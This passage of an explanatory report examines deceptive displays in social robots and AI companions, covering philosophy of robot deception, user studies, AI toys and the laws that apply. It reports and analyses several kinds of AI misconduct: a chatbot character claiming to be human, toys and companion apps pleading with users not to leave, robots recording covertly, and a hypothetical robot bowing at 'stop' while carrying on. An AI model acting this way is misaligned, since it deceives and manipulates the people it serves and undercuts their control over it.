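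In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), Anouk van Maris and colleagues studied older adults, the group that most concerned the Sparrows. People in two retirement villages met a robot eight times over four weeks for educational sessions. The robot behaved either emotively or unemotively. According to the questionnaires, this made no apparent difference to how well people accepted the robot, how they perceived the interaction or how attached they became. Attachment ranged from low to medium and did not appear to grow.

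These results somewhat ease the fear that a few emotional displays will quickly make older people dependent on a robot. They are less informative about deception, because similar ratings for the two kinds of behaviour could mean either that neither misled anyone or that a talking robot misled people equally with or without emotion. The sessions were lessons, not care, and nobody's safety or comfort depended on the robot. The researchers also wanted evidence beyond questionnaires.

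False beliefs about deference should be easier to detect than false beliefs about affection. Researchers could ask people whether a robot will stop and compare their answers with what it does, without asking them to explain what they think a robot is.

### Why performance may not be enough for friendship

Several philosophers, including Danaher and Coeckelbergh, have defended friendship with robots by comparing friends to performers, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life in terms of the theatre. A waiter acts cheerful for customers and relaxes in the kitchen. Friends also perform when they laugh at weak jokes, hide their boredom or tell white lies. If a person can do all this and remain a friend, the argument goes, a robot is not disqualified merely because it does not feel what it shows.

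Coggins thinks this misreads the sociology. Goffman did not claim that people perform all the time, and Coggins argues that friendship requires them to stop. The evidence comes from research on *passing*, in which members of a stigmatised group present themselves as part of the dominant one to avoid discrimination. A gay man who passes as straight at work may drop the performance with one colleague and talk about his life as a gay man, which he hides from others. Coggins holds that all friendships need honest disclosure of this kind. A robot has had no experiences, so it has no life story to disclose, and anyone who counts it as a friend has a false belief.

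A defender of robot friendship could answer that some robots will remember years of shared events and could report them truthfully. Coggins would say that recording events is different from living through them. The dispute then depends on whether machines can have experiences, and Coggins takes current science to show that existing ones cannot. The argument still shows a weakness in the comparison with white lies, because a friend who hides boredom tonight may confide in you tomorrow, while a robot that performs friendship has nothing else to offer.

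Goffman's waiter is a closer model for a home robot than a friend is. Few customers feel cheated when they learn that a waiter's smile was part of the job, but they do if the waiter says "right away" and never brings the food. By that standard, people could tolerate a good deal of warmth that a robot doesn't feel, but very little deference that it doesn't act on.

### The home robot under each position

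These writers' arguments have implications for a robot that bows when its owner tells it to stop, though none of them discusses one. The table compares a robot that bows at every such command with one that bows only after its planner has cancelled the task.

| Position | Bows at every command | Bows only when it is going to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Sparrows and Turkle | Wrong if the owner feels respected, whatever the arm does | Still wrong if the owner feels respected |
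| Coeckelbergh | Inappropriate when the arm carries on | Acceptable where a bow suits the setting |
| Danaher | Deceptive if the arm contradicts the bow and this serves an ulterior end | Not deceptive, even if nobody can show that the robot feels humble |
| Damiano and Dumouchel | A failure of coordination | Good, because the owner knows what to expect |
| Fischer | Unhelpful, because it does not show whether the robot has agreed | Useful, provided that it does not come too late |
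| Clark and Fischer | A character's gesture, with people behind the robot responsible for the arm | A character's gesture that also gives reliable information about the arm |
| Coggins | No basis for friendship | No basis for friendship |

The positions would divide differently over a robot that always stopped and then apologised in a soft voice. Turkle would call the apology empty. Fischer could accept it as a convention that smooths over an interruption, much as people say "sorry" when they bump into a stranger. Danaher would have reason to check whether the robot's behaviour the next day fit the apology. If it reached for the papers again instead of leaving them alone without being told, the apology would begin to look false.

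## When does a display hide what the machine is doing?

A display can suggest something the robot lacks, such as regret behind a soft apology, but it can also draw attention away from something the robot has. Danaher's main example of this second kind comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), an essay on home robots and privacy by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues. A robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a polite guest might while the host changes a shirt, but a hidden video camera keeps recording.

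People use gaze to work out when others can see them, and they adjust by closing a door or putting a letter away. A robot's averted eyes will mislead anyone who assumes that it sees only with its eyes, even someone who doesn't think the robot is modest or feels anything.

### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

Kaminski and colleagues propose five principles for home robots. Four concern data: collecting little of it, stating what it is for, using it only for that purpose, and giving people continuing feedback and a say. The fifth, *honest anthropomorphism*, is that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it can sense or do.

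The essay divides the privacy problems into three types, as the writer Wendy Grossman explains in Pelican Crossing's *Block that metaphor* (2018). *Data privacy* problems arise because a robot that moves around a home can record far more than a speaker on a shelf. *Boundary management* problems arise when people don't know a robot can do something and so can't protect themselves from it. Grossman's examples are heat sensors that see through walls and eyes that keep observing while the robot seems to look elsewhere. *Social or relational* problems arise when designers exploit what people expect of one another, for instance to get them to reveal more than they would if they understood the situation. A robot might also pick up tiny reactions that people can't control and assume nobody notices.

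Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger built on the principle in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019). They call breaches of it *dishonest anthropomorphism*, and they classify the basic types and the harms each can cause. They drew on boundary management theory, which concerns how people control others' access to them, and on philosophical work about prediction and perception. According to Danaher, their central worry is that humanlike features automatically lead people to expect human behaviour, including human limits. Someone who sees two eyes on a robot's face does not expect it to see in infrared. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from people.

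Danaher distinguishes pretending to have a capacity from hiding one. According to *RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, the philosopher Henrik Sætra objects that the two kinds of deception are linked, because people infer hidden states from surface cues. He is right about the averted eyes, which hide the camera by suggesting that the robot can't see. But the distinction still helps in deciding what to fix, as two robots from 2026 show.

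*Perception Is All You Need* (2026) describes a cardboard character with no camera, microphone or other sensor, whose painted eyes seem to watch a child. When the child's attention drifts, a caregiver pauses the character's speech so that it appears to be waiting. The display gives a false impression of sight but does not conceal any recording, and the paper suggests that parents who would refuse a robot with a camera might accept this character.

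The bedside robot in *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) comes closer to what Kaminski and colleagues wanted. When someone shows it a palm, its controller is meant to turn the head to the wall and retract the lens. In an early prototype, the camera lens was also the pupil of the robot's eye, so turning the eye away would also turn the camera away. The trials did not include this behaviour, and nobody has tested whether people understand it. A robot with a microphone could still listen while looking away.

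### Why Danaher calls it betrayal

Companies already collect data through phones and websites. To explain why collecting it through a robot might be worse, Danaher draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A sale is a thin relation, limited in time and governed mostly by a contract. Family and friendship are thick relations, held together by a sense of belonging, a common history and shared meaning, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. For Margalit, betrayal is whatever gives someone good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

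Danaher applies this to robots as follows:

1. Companies design and market some robots as companions, friends or carers.
2. Such a robot can build a thick relation with its user by sharing events, reacting to them, laughing along and helping out.
3. The user can then expect loyalty, whatever the sales contract says.
4. If the robot's displays hide that it is working against the user's interests, it betrays that relation.

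He does not apply this to every machine. A robot that makes coffee in a café may remain in a thin relation with its customers, and ordinary rules about honesty would then be enough.

The second step is the hardest to accept. Margalit himself suggests that only humans have thick relations. Danaher relies here on his ethical behaviourism and concludes that anyone who dismisses all robot friendship as fake will struggle to explain why a spying companion is worse than a spying website. This seems too strong. When a swindler fakes a romance to get at someone's savings, the victim suffers more than a theft, because they trusted the swindler and had been given reasons to. If the same is true of robots, a spying companion can still be worse than a spying website, even if Turkle is right that simulated love is never love.

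Danaher also considers whether people expect less loyalty from robots, since some experiments suggest that people judge robots more by results than by rules. He replies that those experiments used artificial dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, which reveal little about companions, and that they measured what people expect, while his argument is about what people are owed.

Danaher argues that a robot's loyalty belongs to its user rather than to the company that made it, because the user shares a life with it. But he accepts that a loyal robot might deceive outsiders on its user's behalf, and compares it to a father who covers up his son's vandalism. The betrayal argument therefore protects a visitor to the house much less than it protects the owner. If the owner wants the robot to look away from guests while filming them, its loyalty to the owner contributes to the deception.

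### Whose purposes a signal serves

Danaher's "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, about whose purposes a robot's signals serve, also applies to visitors. Those purposes can be benign, as when the caregiver who controls the cardboard character uses its painted gaze to help a child pay attention.

In Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, the law scholar Woodrow Hartzog says the key is to ask "whom does the robot serve". A robot may serve different parties with different signals. A home robot's bow helps its owner if it means the arm will stop. If the same robot sighs whenever the owner lets a paid plan lapse, the sigh helps the company.

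When Leong and Selinger presented a draft at a conference, some people there thought abuse would be a better target than dishonesty. Grossman points out that laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist, and that all interface design nudges users towards some choices. Another paper at the conference argued that mobile health apps are designed more to change what people spend than to improve their health, and that users often can't see this. Such an app might count steps accurately and praise the user only after a long walk, so dishonesty is a poor description of what is wrong with it. It does describe the averted eyes well.

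### Three kinds of deferential display

If the home robot bows at the word "stop" before its planner has decided anything, the bow hides no decision. An owner who feels respected is mistaken, but someone who knows that robots feel nothing can treat the bow as decoration. An owner who takes it as a promise to stop will soon see the arm keep moving.

If the planner has already committed the arm to carrying on, the bow hides a fact the owner needs. Knowing that the robot feels nothing doesn't help, because the owner is mistaken about what the arm will do. Drivers likewise expect a car to turn when its indicator flashes, though they know the indicator has no feelings. Someone who sees the robot as a mere machine may even trust the bow more, because they assume engineers connect signals to what they signal.

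Danaher notes that a robot may really have the state it displays and use the display to hide another. If the home robot stops every time it bows, its owner may come to trust it in the study as well as the kitchen. The company could then use it to photograph the papers there without disturbing them. The robot's record of stopping is good evidence that it will stop, but it doesn't show where the pictures go.

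It is even harder to tell when a warm manner serves a seller. For example, an avatar might sell two phone contracts with the same service. One costs €20 a month and pays the seller a commission of €30, while the other costs €30 a month and pays €90. The avatar is patient, apologises for interruptions and gives way on everything the customer asks about, such as the colour of the phone. But its instructions are to offer the more expensive contract and mention the cheaper one only if asked. A customer who doesn't ask pays an extra €240 over two years.

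That customer may know that the avatar isn't fond of anyone. The customer may still reasonably think that a company that took the trouble to make an assistant patient also made it helpful, and the patience is real. The voice may also affect the customer's choice without changing any belief, as it seems to have done in Torre's investment game. And the customer never sees the contract that the avatar left out, whereas the owner of the home robot can see the arm move. Knowing how the software picks its offers would protect this customer.

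### What people think of the three types

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked whether ordinary people share Danaher's view that hiding a capacity is the worst type of deception. They recruited 498 people online and gave each person one of three written scenarios. In the medical scenario, a robot lets an elderly woman believe that her dead husband is still alive. In the cleaning scenario, a housekeeping robot secretly records the guests in a rented holiday home. In the retail scenario, a shop robot says that it is in pain while helping a worker move something heavy. The worker tells it to stop, and a colleague has to take over.

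| | Medical: lie about the world | Cleaning: hidden recording | Retail: pretended pain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How deceptive (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 98 people | 38 people | 45 people |
| Said nothing could justify it | 10 people | 58 people | 38 people |
| Thought nobody but the robot was deceptive | 78.6% | 19.9% | 75.3% |

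Participants judged the hidden recording most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the lie and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence of pain. The type of scenario affected approval (eta squared = .35) far more than perceived deceptiveness (.06), so approval depended on more than how deceptive the robot seemed.

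Participants' justifications also suggest that they could defend a deception most easily when it helped the person deceived. Of the 98 who defended the lie to Maria, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings. To justify the recording, 23 mentioned burglary or safety and 15 mentioned checking the quality of the robot's work. To justify the show of pain, 44 said it helped the robot bond with its colleagues and one mentioned scientific research. Of those who read about the robot that recorded guests, 111 named the owner or manager of the property as deceptive, and 16 named the programmer or maker.

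Philosophers disagree about whether a robot's show of feeling is deceptive. The researchers therefore expected more people to be unsure about the pretended pain than about the other two, but they did not find this.

The study gives Danaher's ranking some support, but it can't show that the type of deception caused the differences in people's judgments. Each type appeared in only one story, and the stories also differed in who benefited, who lost out and how private the setting was. Secret filming in a bedroom would probably anger people even if the camera were in a smoke alarm. The study didn't test that version, so it can't support the betrayal argument's claim that a humanlike robot makes secret recording worse. The guests had also only just met the robot. If people condemn the recording this strongly without a thick relation, betrayal can't be the whole explanation.

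Attention was also a problem, since only 60 percent of participants in the cleaning group explicitly named the recording when the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging. All of them were also only reading about a robot. Someone who reads that a robot is secretly filming knows this from the start, whereas a real guest would first have to find out.

Rosero and colleagues point to a real case similar to theirs. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that robot vacuum cleaners on trial in people's homes had taken pictures of children and of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. The maker, iRobot, confirmed where the pictures came from and said that the people in those homes had agreed to the recording. People who have signed a consent form can still be surprised without a misleading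 display, since a robot vacuum cleaner has no face to turn away.

### Experiments with robots that mislead

Experiments with robots have mostly studied milder deception, often in games. According to Esposito and colleagues, players may fail to tell an honest robot from a deceptive one at first and then grow more suspicious. A robot arm that makes an obvious feint fools people only until they get used to it, while subtle or changing movements keep them uncertain. A bow that always came before disobedience would probably lose its effect in the same way, but one that was usually true and occasionally false could keep working for much longer.

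*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a straightforward handover with one based on the trick of street vendors who offer a cone and then whisk it away. People enjoyed the trick more (eta squared = .45) and even thought the robot slightly more competent. But they felt less safe and rated the robot less transparent (.36), less benevolent (.27) and less ethical (.15). They trusted it less even though they had seen through the deception and lost nothing by it. A robot caught hiding something important seems unlikely to be trusted more.

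A warm display does not always have the effect its maker wants. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), a social robot interviewed people about their study habits, either matching its expressions to their emotions or staying neutral. People who met the matching robot were more likely to credit it with thoughts, feelings and intentions, but it was no more persuasive and did not lead them to talk about themselves in a more emotional or personal way. The researchers suspect that the topic or the familiar study room where the interviews took place may have been partly responsible.

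Esposito and colleagues suggest giving robots involuntary-looking signs of lying, such as extra blinking or fidgeting, so that a robot that deceives someone for their own good also reveals the deception. This could work in the classroom game they propose. But a company that wanted to conceal a recording would have no reason to add such signs, and people would doubt a robot that looked nervous while telling the truth.

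### Companions that ask people to stay

A meek appearance can make data collection seem harmless. In *Super cute home robots are coming, but think twice* (2017), Lacey and Caudwell noticed that home robots such as Jibo and Kuri each lacked something engineers could have supplied, such as limbs, speech or the ability to move. They call these gaps "visible signs of powerlessness" and argue that such robots seem to rank below their owners while gaining access to an unprecedented amount of personal data. They based this argument on the robots' designs and did not measure whether owners became less careful.

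Miko, a small plastic robot for children, is a more recent example. Its tagline is "Built to be your new best friend" (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). In January 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn brought one to a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing and complained that it told children things like "please don't go!" and "take me with you" (Education Week, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). The company warns in its disclaimer that it "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners" (The National, 2025).

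Few products fit Danaher's argument so well. The company markets the robot as a friend, the robot talks like one, and third parties may benefit from what it picks up. Miko discloses this to parents who read the disclaimer, but not to the child who hears the plea. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) says that children often confide in their favourite toys and don't fully understand that AI toys are recording them. The senator's examples show that the robot produced these lines, but not that anyone wrote them to keep children playing or that a child's words ever reached an advertiser.

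The consumer group PIRG tested four AI toys in 2025, including the Miko 3, and two of them at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Common Sense Media (2026), which also assessed Miko, argues that companies design AI toys to create attachment and then exploit it through subscriptions. In its poll, 22 percent of parents wanted AI toys to be companions and 56 percent said they did not.

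The companies have said little about the pleading. OpenAI, whose models run in some AI toys, told reporters that it forbids using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors and monitors developers for this, OPB reported. That statement doesn't settle whether a toy that begs a child to stay is exploiting the child. FoloToy withdrew a teddy bear that PIRG had tested, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. But PIRG had also found toys that discussed sex in detail, so the withdrawal doesn't show that FoloToy objected to toys acting dismayed at a goodbye.

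The evidence that such goodbyes work is better for users of companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative replies to people who were trying to end a conversation. These replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The most effective replies aroused curiosity, for example by hinting at something the user would miss. Needy or controlling replies made people angry, and many of them came back only briefly, to object. "Please don't go!" is closer to the needy kind, so it might annoy an adult. A child could respond differently, since a display of sadness can signal a need for help and make people more willing to comply, as *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) notes.

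An adult can at least remember that the companion is software, but some products make even that harder. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips describes asking several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on the site Character.ai answered that she was, and the reply described her tilting her head and laughing softly. A companion on another service, Nastia, said it was "not quite human" but felt very much alive. Some users will take the first answer as part of a story they chose to enter, but anyone who sincerely wanted to know got a false answer accompanied by a friendly gesture.

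## Which laws and standards already apply?

Rules written for AI mostly require companies to disclose that a machine is a machine, or forbid them to manipulate people into serious harm. In the European Union, a company whose sales avatar passes for human now risks a fine of millions of euros. These rules pose less risk to a company whose home robot bows to someone and then goes on clearing the table. Older laws against misleading consumers fit that case better, as does a European rule on machinery that applies from January 2027.

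### Disclosing that a machine is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn by first contact that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

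The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the disclosure duties kept their August date. Only one deadline in Article 50 changed. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), companies whose systems generated synthetic audio, images, video or text before August had until 2 December to start marking the output in a machine-readable way. The mark helps software recognise a synthetic voice, but it doesn't show listeners whether the voice's warmth is an honest signal.

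Article 50 does little for the owner of the home robot, who can already see that it is a robot. It does more for the customer of a lifelike sales avatar, but once the company has disclosed that the avatar is an AI, the article doesn't limit how warmly the avatar smiles. A company might argue that a notice at the top of the screen is enough even if the character below it claims to be human, as the character Phillips questioned did.

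The AI Act mentions smiles, hand movements and whispering only in people, not in robots or avatars. Companies that use AI to infer emotions from such signs must tell the people concerned. Merely detecting a visible expression does not count as inferring an emotion, so the virtual counsellor that copied people's smiles would probably be exempt from this duty too.

New York and California were the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must tell users at the start that they are not talking to a human, and again every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day an operator violates the law.

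California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its human-like features and its ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed the restriction.

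A talking toy sold as a child's best friend could fall under either law. Its maker would then have to give the child regular reminders, but the toy would still be allowed to plead with the child not to leave. The home robot would probably fall outside both laws, because clearing a table does not simulate a relationship.

China's rules deal more with attachment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies published measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted the measures.

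China's draft rules of December 2025 targeted systems that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI powered human like interaction services* lists the channels covered as text, images, audio and video. A soft voice or a rendered smile fits that list, but a physical bow fits it less well, and a table-clearing robot might not count as offering emotional interaction at all. The draft also required companion services to let users leave without obstruction and to end the session promptly when asked. A toy that said "Please don't go!" would come close to breaking that rule, particularly if it then kept talking.

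### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The wording of its first ban, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, has four main elements:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
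3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system need not use a deceptive technique.

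The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for violations, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*.

The wording does not limit "techniques" to words, so a gaze, a bow or a tone of voice can count. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the examples of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and defraud someone, and of a toy that uses praise and rewards to lead children into increasingly dangerous challenges. In both examples, though, the manner serves an obviously harmful scheme. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that each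 case needs its own assessment.

Suppose a home robot bows, its owner turns back to the stove, and the robot's arm sweeps a pile of papers into the recycling. The bow could be a deceptive technique, and without it the owner would have moved the papers. If the papers were old bills, the harm would not be significant. If they included a passport needed for a flight the next morning, the owner would have a better case. CMS notes that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, so a large enough financial loss would count.

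The avatar that sells the more expensive phone contract has a similar advantage. The extra €240 is a financial loss, but most customers could absorb it. A customer in debt might not be able to, and the company might then also have exploited that customer's economic situation. A child is clearly vulnerable to a toy that begs them to stay, but ten more minutes of play is hardly significant harm, so a regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as lasting distress or dependence.

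It is uncertain whether many small losses together count as significant harm. The ban covers harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that 100,000 households that each lost a few papers have suffered significant harm as a group. The company would answer that each household's harm is trivial and should be counted separately.

No regulator has publicly tested these arguments. The Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the Act's bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement. It also describes responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered among authorities.

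### Misleading consumers

Before anyone drafted these rules, the legal scholar Ryan Calo saw that the law was poorly prepared for machines that act like people. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), he argued that an interface that seems like a person can damage privacy even if it collects no data. People who feel watched behave differently and lose some of the benefit of being alone. Encryption and anonymity cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from how the machine looks and sounds. The students who answered faster when the robot Nao looked at them are a small example of this effect. Calo also thought the same human-like design could protect privacy by making people notice when a machine is collecting information.

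In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), Hartzog proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, regulate such machines. The FTC already had experience with companies' communications, internal procedures and product design, which he considered the three crucial matters for consumer robots. He also thought its habit of moving gradually and deferring to industry standards would let the technology develop.

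The FTC enforces a law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its policy since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct towards it. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone, and the FTC need not show significant harm.

Pictures can mislead as well as words. In 1965 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC over a television commercial that seemed to show a razor shaving sandpaper softened by shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand. If a fake demonstration can be a false claim, a bow by a robot or avatar probably can be one too.

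The home robot fits this test better than it fits the AI Act's ban. An owner who leaves papers on the table because the robot bowed has changed their conduct towards the product, whether or not the papers were valuable. The FTC would mainly have to show that reasonable owners take the bow to mean that the robot has agreed to stop. A company could reply that owners take the bow as a sign that the robot has heard them, or as decoration.

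The separate ban on unfair practices applies only if a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury. If each of 100,000 households loses $10 worth of papers, the injury is $1 million. But owners who have seen the robot ignore them several times could avoid further losses by picking up the papers themselves.

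A company that loses such a case may not have to pay much. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general law. Instead it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of recovering consumers' money. One remaining way requires the FTC to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. So although the FTC can prove deception without showing what the company knew, that knowledge may decide whether customers get their money back.

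In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they assess their chatbots' effects on children, but it did not accuse them of breaking the law.

European consumer law has a comparable ban on misleading commercial practices. It covers a product's overall presentation and does not require significant harm. But the practice must be likely to affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something, pay for it or keep it. A robot's bow in a shop demonstration could easily affect such a decision, but the ban would be harder to apply to a bow in the owner's kitchen months after the sale.

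### A European rule on gestures

The rule closest to covering a robot's bow is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its ergonomics requirements cover machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour is designed to evolve. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, in words and through gestures, facial expressions or body movement. It must also communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

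A robot that bows and then carries on with what it was doing does poorly under this standard, because it signals a plan it does not have. Nobody would need to prove that the robot manipulated anyone, changed their decision or harmed them. The standard also suits engineers, who can check before sale whether the robot's signals match its next actions.

The home robot's maker could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the regulation excludes many household electrical appliances, which come under other safety laws. The rule may therefore apply more clearly to a robot in a hospital or warehouse than to one in a kitchen. The maker could also argue that the robot runs on fixed rules and does not evolve.

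The Digital Omnibus made machinery law more important for robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the changes, explains that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component, which helps determine whether a product's AI is high-risk. A component must now be intended by its provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for convenience or to assist users does not qualify. A company could therefore describe the bow as a convenience, even if owners use it to judge whether it is safe to reach across the table.

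If an owner reached across and the arm struck their hand, product liability law would matter more than any of these rules. New EU rules cover products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its presentation, among other things, when they decide this. A robot that looks as if it has agreed to stop could raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

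### Voluntary rules and company codes

In 2010 a group of experts convened by two British research councils drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group accepted that a robot might give the illusion of real intelligence, as long as anyone dealing with it could find out what it was and perhaps what it was for.

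The principle covers appearance and movement as much as speech, but it refers to vulnerable users, which leaves out most owners of the home robot, who are ordinary adults and know that it is a machine. The provision for finding out what a robot does would help them more if it also covered what the bow means. The British Standards Institution later included deception among the ethical hazards in BS 8611, a guide for robot designers published in 2016 and revised in 2023.

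The engineering association IEEE has a more specialised standard on emulated empathy, IEEE 7014-2024. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for systems that can identify, respond to or simulate emotional and cognitive states. The standard clearly covers a sympathetic face or a caring voice. It also covers a bow that simulates shame or humility, but a designer who meant the bow only as a polite acknowledgement could say that it simulates no emotion. Neither the British principles nor the standard carries a penalty, though a customer could make the standard a contract requirement.

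Companies have also written their own rules. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbade customers to use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Its wording was close to the AI Act's, but it referred to distorting behaviour and impairing decisions without the Act's "materially" and "appreciably", so on paper a smaller effect would have been enough to breach the code. Microsoft has since combined its codes for generative AI, face recognition and text-to-speech into one code, designed to fit better with laws such as the AI Act. Only Microsoft can enforce such terms against its customers, because a person misled by a customer's avatar is not a party to the contract.

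Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) applies to the company's own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes it as a 37-page document about keeping humans in control, meant to guide model development from 2027 onward. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

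Unlike most of the rules discussed here, these requirements concern what a model does. If such a model ran the home robot and followed the code, it would leave the papers alone when told to stop. It would comply even if it were curt and didn't bow, and charm would not excuse it if it carried on. But the code is a draft, and a company's promise about its own models gives an owner no right to compensation when a model breaks it.

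Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, addressed manner more directly two days after Revell's report. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that companies must not train AI systems to act as though they have feelings. He criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He writes that Claude's later expressions of uncertainty about itself are "not evidence of anything", because the training made them predictable.

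Like a bow at every command, a model's words cannot show whether it has feelings if training would produce the same words either way. This argument does not support Suleyman's further claim that AI systems definitely have no feelings, and he accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled. His proposal also would not affect most deferential displays, because a robot can lower its head and say "I'll stop" without suggesting that it feels anything.

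### Proving a case against the bow

The rules that could reach the home robot's bow require different things of whoever brings the case.

| Rule | Intent | Effect on the owner | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | None to cause harm, but the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive | A decision the owner would not otherwise have taken | Significant, or reasonably likely to be |
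| FTC, deception | None | Likely to mislead a reasonable owner on something that matters | None |
| FTC, unfairness | None | No deception needed | Substantial, not reasonably avoidable, and not outweighed by benefits |
| EU consumer law | None | Likely to affect a decision such as buying or keeping the robot | None |
| Machinery Regulation | None | None | None |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban on manipulation applies even without intent to manipulate. But a company could still rely on the word "purposefully" in the ban and argue that its engineers linked the bow to the word "stop" only so that the robot would react quickly, not to deceive anyone. Records would help to test that defence. It would be weak if the company's own trials had shown that owners took the bow for agreement, and the company had kept the design because they rated the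 robot as more obedient.

Such records may not exist for a speech-to-speech model, because it can have a soft voice without any engineer having chosen it. A regulator would then have to rely on the effect.

Proving the effect takes an experiment, because nobody can observe what an owner would have done if the robot had not bowed. Suppose 40 percent of owners leave the papers on the table when the robot only says that it will stop, and 50 percent do when it also bows. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 owners in each group. Most of the experiments on robots and trust described earlier had far fewer participants. An owner with a grievance could not run such an experiment, but a company with 100,000 robots in people's homes could do it in a week by switching off the bow in some of them.

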